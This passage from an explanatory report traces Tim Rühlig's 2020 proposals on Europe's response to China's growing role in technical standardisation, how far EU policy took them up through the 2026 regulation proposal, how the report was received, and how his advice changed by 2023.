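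Rühlig then asked whether standard-setting would remain cooperative and whether it would keep one main set of institutions. If both happen, the existing organisations will gradually adapt to greater Chinese influence, and if neither does, rival institutions will compete. He doubted that a mixed outcome could last, because states that treated each other as rivals inside ISO would make it dysfunctional, and two separate organisations in the same field would each try to make their standards apply worldwide.

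Rühlig expected the outcome might differ between industries. Voo and Creemers explain why some could split more easily than others. The world manages with several kinds of plug socket, but a shared 5G standard helps companies recover trillions of dollars of investment, and the internet would break into separate networks if countries stopped using the same basic protocols.

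## What the report asked Europe to do and how it was received

Europe has more to lose than most if states start to compete over standards. Rühlig wrote in 2021 that the EU had traditionally held more influence in this field than the size of its economy would suggest. China's gains threaten that position, and the 2020 report's argument implied three further problems.

European companies would have to pay more in licence fees or redesign their products if standards committees adopted Chinese designs. European suppliers could also find it harder to sell to countries that had built railways or power grids to Chinese standards, even if European engineers did well in ISO. The committees might also work less well. European influence depends on delegates judging proposals on technical merit, so a European government that treats a committee as a diplomatic contest also weakens that influence.

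### The proposals

Rühlig proposed an "EU Standards 2025 Fund" to help small firms take part in standardisation. There is a good case for such a subsidy, because a small manufacturer that sends an engineer to a committee bears the whole cost, while rivals that send no one can also use the finished standard. A large company may still find participation worthwhile because it sells more of the products that the standard covers.

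Rühlig also asked for a task force in the Commission, a coordinator in Brussels, a yearly summit and a platform for sharing experience. These would cost little, but their effect would depend on the powers they were given. For example, companies would stay in charge if the coordinator only passed on information, but not if the coordinator decided which drafts Europeans should support.

Rühlig wanted the EU to tie its aid and trade deals with countries outside Europe to international standards. This addresses lock-in, because a country whose railway follows international standards can choose among more suppliers later. But the condition only works if Europe offers the money. Ethiopia turned to China after it failed to secure a French loan for its railway, so conditions on European loans would have made no difference there.

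The boldest proposal was a "Beijing Agreement" between China and the standards bodies ISO and IEC. The name follows those of Europe's Vienna and Frankfurt Agreements with the two bodies. A similar agreement could lead China to adopt more international standards at home, which would make its market easier to enter. It could also help Chinese drafts become international standards more quickly, as the existing agreements do for European drafts.

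Rühlig also supported SAC's reform of the Chinese system. The publisher, Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, called the reform a possible "window of opportunity" for Europe to influence China's approach on its web page for *Technical Standardisation* (2020).

The value of both proposals depends on why China adopts so few international standards. In *Transatlantic tech de-risking from China* (2023), his written testimony to a US congressional commission, Rühlig gave two possible reasons. China may want influence in the international organisations without accepting their merit. Or the cause may be bureaucratic: SAC tries to limit the number of national standards, so Chinese experts prefer to fill the available places with their own, which create more work and jobs than adopting someone else's. An agreement with ISO and IEC could help SAC counter resistance at home if the cause is bureaucratic, but if China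 mainly wants influence, the agreement would strengthen its position and require it to give up little.

### Self-regulation and political direction

Rühlig urged Europe to preserve a system run mainly by industry, yet several of his proposals would give officials a larger part in it. These aims are compatible up to a point. Governments can fund travel or training, which affects who can attend a committee, without directing how anyone votes. There is also room for more officials, since commercial firms make up 93.6% of the participants in the global consortia that write digital standards and government agencies 0.2%, according to the 2023 testimony.

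The aims conflict once officials start to choose the technology. A delegate might then defend a design because Brussels prefers it, which is the behaviour Europeans object to in Chinese delegates.

Clingendael's 2025 report, *Standardisation with Chinese Characteristics* (Ferreira Gomes, Okano-Heijmans et al., 2025), came closer to that line. It advised the Netherlands and the EU to learn from the way China "orchestrates" its private sector. It proposed public procurement, targeted funding and training, none of which requires a ministry to write standards. Still, the report was recommending parts of China's approach, which Rühlig had warned in 2020 other states might copy.

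Rühlig also argued for looser merger rules, a position that follows from his account of China's national champions. The question was topical because in February 2019 the Commission had blocked the merger of Siemens' and Alstom's rail businesses, expecting it to raise prices for signalling systems and very high-speed trains.

The merger proposal is the weakest of his ideas as a standards policy. Two firms do not gain engineers by merging, and the new company may send one expert to a committee where the two firms used to send one each. A merger also reduces the competition that Voo and Creemers saw as a safeguard in the committees. A dominant European signalling company could lock in its customers much as a Chinese one could.

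### What the EU did

The European Commission published a standardisation strategy in February 2022. In *Technical Standardization and Innovation in a Changing Geopolitical Landscape* (2023), Rühlig remarked on how much strategic importance the responsible commissioner, Thierry Breton, had given to such a technical subject. The Commission wanted to identify early the standards that would be needed in fields such as chips and hydrogen, and to make the European system more inclusive. It also planned to strengthen Europe's position abroad, connect research to standard-setting and train new experts. Parts of the strategy resemble Rühlig's proposals, but no known document credits his report with the strategy or with any later EU measure.

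EU policy came closest to the report's recommendations on coordination. In the strategy, the Commission introduced a Chief Standardisation Officer and a hub of expertise. It then set up a High-Level Forum of 55 members, including governments, standards organisations, companies and civil society groups. The Forum was supposed to meet twice a year, more often than the summit Rühlig proposed, but Ferreira Gomes and colleagues report that it did not meet in 2024. They suggested annual meetings between the Commission and member states to agree on priorities, and a platform to monitor what China and others were doing in the committees, because that information was scattered across many sources.

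No fund like the one Rühlig proposed appears to have been created. Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's main law on standardisation, already provided a legal basis for financing the European process, according to Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026). The Commission urged national governments to do more for small firms, universities and civil society, but Ferreira Gomes and colleagues found that most had not responded with substantive plans or investments. SMEunited, an association of small businesses, was still asking for dedicated EU funding at a hearing in March 2026, according to *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026) by the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions.

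**Voting in ETSI.** The EU also changed who votes on some telecommunications standards. EUbusiness' *EU agrees upgrade for European standardisation system* reported the agreement in October 2022. Under the amended Regulation 1025/2012, national standards bodies, rather than individual companies, vote on the ETSI standards that support EU laws. Rühlig told the American commission that the change was meant to reduce the influence of Huawei and other Chinese multinationals. Unpublished analyses had found that voting rights were concentrated among the 20 largest participating firms, many of them Chinese.

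The new rule covers less than 5% of ETSI's work, but critics feared it would be the first step towards ending ETSI's role as an international organisation. Most of the criticism came from American companies. The amendment is also in tension with the argument for looser merger rules, since the EU was trying to reduce large companies' power in standard-setting.

Rühlig was less worried about CEN and CENELEC. Experts from companies based in China contributed to around 40 of their technical committees, but he thought the need for consensus and the required involvement of small firms, consumers and trade unions were strong safeguards.

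### The 2026 proposal

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new law to replace Regulation 1025/2012, as The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reported the next day. Ferreira Gomes and colleagues had complained that the Commission's main competitiveness plan, published in January 2025, contained no concrete initiative on standards. The European Commission (2025), however, says it announced the revision in that same plan.

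The Commission mainly wants to speed up standards development. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), it expects the average time to develop a standard to fall from six years to four. It would set clearer deadlines for the standards it requests and let companies use interim results to show that they comply with the law. The proposal would also strengthen EU coordination in international standardisation. Stéphane Séjourné, an executive vice-president of the Commission, said Europe had to "continue to set the rules". His remark is close to the view of standards as state power that Rühlig described in 2020.

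Two of the changes would give the Commission more choice over who writes European specifications. It could send requests to standards bodies other than CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, which would bring Europe slightly closer to the American system of many competing organisations. The proposal would also clarify when the Commission may use "common specifications", technical requirements that it adopts itself if no suitable standard is ready. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ's *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), an analysis from a Greek organisation for open technologies, welcomes the first change but warns that the second could fragment the system unless common specifications remain a last resort.

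ΕΕΛΛΑΚ also describes a planned Centre of Excellence in the Commission, which would build on the officer and hub from 2022. The centre would coordinate the Commission's work on standards and its relations with the standards organisations. It is the closest step yet to Rühlig's task force, although ΕΕΛΛΑΚ says its appointments and working arrangements need more detail.

Standards organisations would have to publish a list of everyone who takes part in developing each standard. Ferreira Gomes and colleagues had asked for such openness in 2025. Researchers could then check claims about Chinese influence against committee records, whereas Rühlig had to rely heavily on anonymous interviews.

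Small firms would get stronger rights to representation, but their associations are not satisfied. In a press release, EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), SMEunited objected that the proposal could limit their role to standards that support EU laws. In SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on 3 December, SMEunited and two other associations called for stronger representation. A right to attend is also of limited use to a firm that cannot spare an engineer, the problem Rühlig's fund was meant to solve. The European Parliament and the Council still have to consider the proposal.

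It also does not address much of what Clingendael found missing in 2025. Ferreira Gomes and colleagues wanted national strategies, earlier involvement in new fields and more money for experts, all of which depend largely on member states. They also criticised Europe's limited share of technical leadership posts. This criticism is hard to reconcile with Germany's lead in their own count of ISO secretariats. It applies better to digital technology, where Teleanu found the United States ahead.

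### Policy outside Europe

The EU has made less visible progress on the proposals concerning other countries. Its Global Gateway programme aims to mobilise up to 300 billion euros for infrastructure in partner countries between 2021 and 2027, which gives it a way to promote international standards. But in 2023 Rühlig was still asking the EU and the United States to include such standards in all their infrastructure financing. In 2025 Ferreira Gomes and colleagues were still calling for standards to become part of Global Gateway projects, so this had probably not become normal practice by then.

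Cooperation with Washington went further for a time. The EU and the United States used their Trade and Technology Council to share information about standards and to coordinate before ITU leadership elections. Rühlig's best example was a 2023 meeting in Luleå, Sweden, where the two sides agreed on a common approach to international standards for charging heavy electric vehicles. He expected the agreement to help those standards compete with a system that China and Japan were developing together.

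No Beijing Agreement appears to have followed. Supporting SAC's reform also became less promising after October 2021, when the State Council left streamlining of the domestic system out of its Outline.

### Reception

There is little direct evidence of how people used the 2020 report. Reinhard Bütikofer, then a Green member of the European Parliament, wrote the foreword. The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung announced him as a panellist for the Brussels launch on 3 March 2020, along with Hein Bollens, deputy head of the Commission's standardisation unit, and Elena Santiago Cid, director general of CEN and CENELEC. The report could therefore reach people able to act on it, but a place on the panel does not show that they agreed with it.

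Later texts share some material with Rühlig's report. Clingendael's 2025 report, for example, gives the same total for China's standards agreements, but the figure could have come from another source. General ideas such as better coordination or more money for experts are even harder to trace to one author.

Rühlig's own standing is much better documented. In December 2021 the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China presented his next large study, *The Shape of Things to Come*, in *European Chamber cautions that China's state-centric approach to standardisation risks standards decoupling* (2021). The study drew press attention, and the South China Morning Post quoted the Chamber's president, Joerg Wuttke, complaining of "a decent amount of complacency in Europe".

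By June 2023 Rühlig was a senior research fellow at the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP). That month he testified for the first time before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress. His USCC biography also lists him as an observer at the EU's High-Level Forum. He worked on secondment at the European Commission in 2023–24. StandICT.eu's *Geopolitics of ICT standardisation* (2024), the programme for a September webinar, introduces him as a senior analyst at the EU Institute for Security Studies. These roles gave him several ways to influence policy, so even a clear match between his ideas and an EU decision would not prove that the 2020 report led to the decision.

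### How his advice changed

In the 2021 study, Rühlig organised his advice around politicisation, the possible separation of Chinese and Western standards, and the shift in power towards China. According to DGAP's summary, he addressed European governments, European companies and the Chinese government. His proposals included a "foresight dialogue" on standards within the EU.

The 2023 testimony differs more from the 2020 report:

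| Subject | 2020 report | 2023 testimony |
|---|---|---|
| China | A "Beijing Agreement" and support for SAC's reform | Cooperation if China follows the rules; joint complaints and possible sanctions over discrimination |
| Officials | A task force and a coordinator in Brussels | More state representatives in standards organisations |
| Funding | A fund for small firms | Support for strategically important standards, civil society groups and university courses |
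| Infrastructure abroad | Aid and trade deals tied to international standards | International standards in all EU and US infrastructure financing |
| Security | No comparable main proposal | A transatlantic register of security-relevant projects, possibly within NATO |

Some of the difference is due to the audience. The American commission was interested in cooperation between Washington and Europe, so Rühlig had less reason to discuss posts in Brussels, and the EU already had a strategy by then. But his advice on China had also become firmer. In 2020 he wanted Europe to help Chinese reformers, while in 2023 he wanted the EU and the United States to press China together when it broke the rules or treated foreign companies unfairly.

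He also became more willing to accept a role for the state. Some companies and other participants had criticised the EU's 2022 strategy as too state-centric. Rühlig answered that policy had to change, but warned that too much interference could lead Europe and the United States to adopt parts of China's approach. He proposed that standards organisations consider human rights as well as technical quality, at least in sensitive fields such as AI. That would protect values he considers important but also make the committees more openly political.

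Rühlig called China's growing role in standardisation neither surprising nor a threat in itself. He did not conclude that Europe should keep China out, because he thought that resisting all Chinese influence would push it to build rival organisations. One possible rival, an industry group for wireless networking called the WLAN Application Alliance, started work in Shenzhen in September 2022, and Rühlig had heard rumours of at least five more such alliances. China had also announced plans for groups that would work in English and attract foreign companies. If these succeed, they could draw work away from the mostly American consortia that write many digital standards, and possibly from ETSI.
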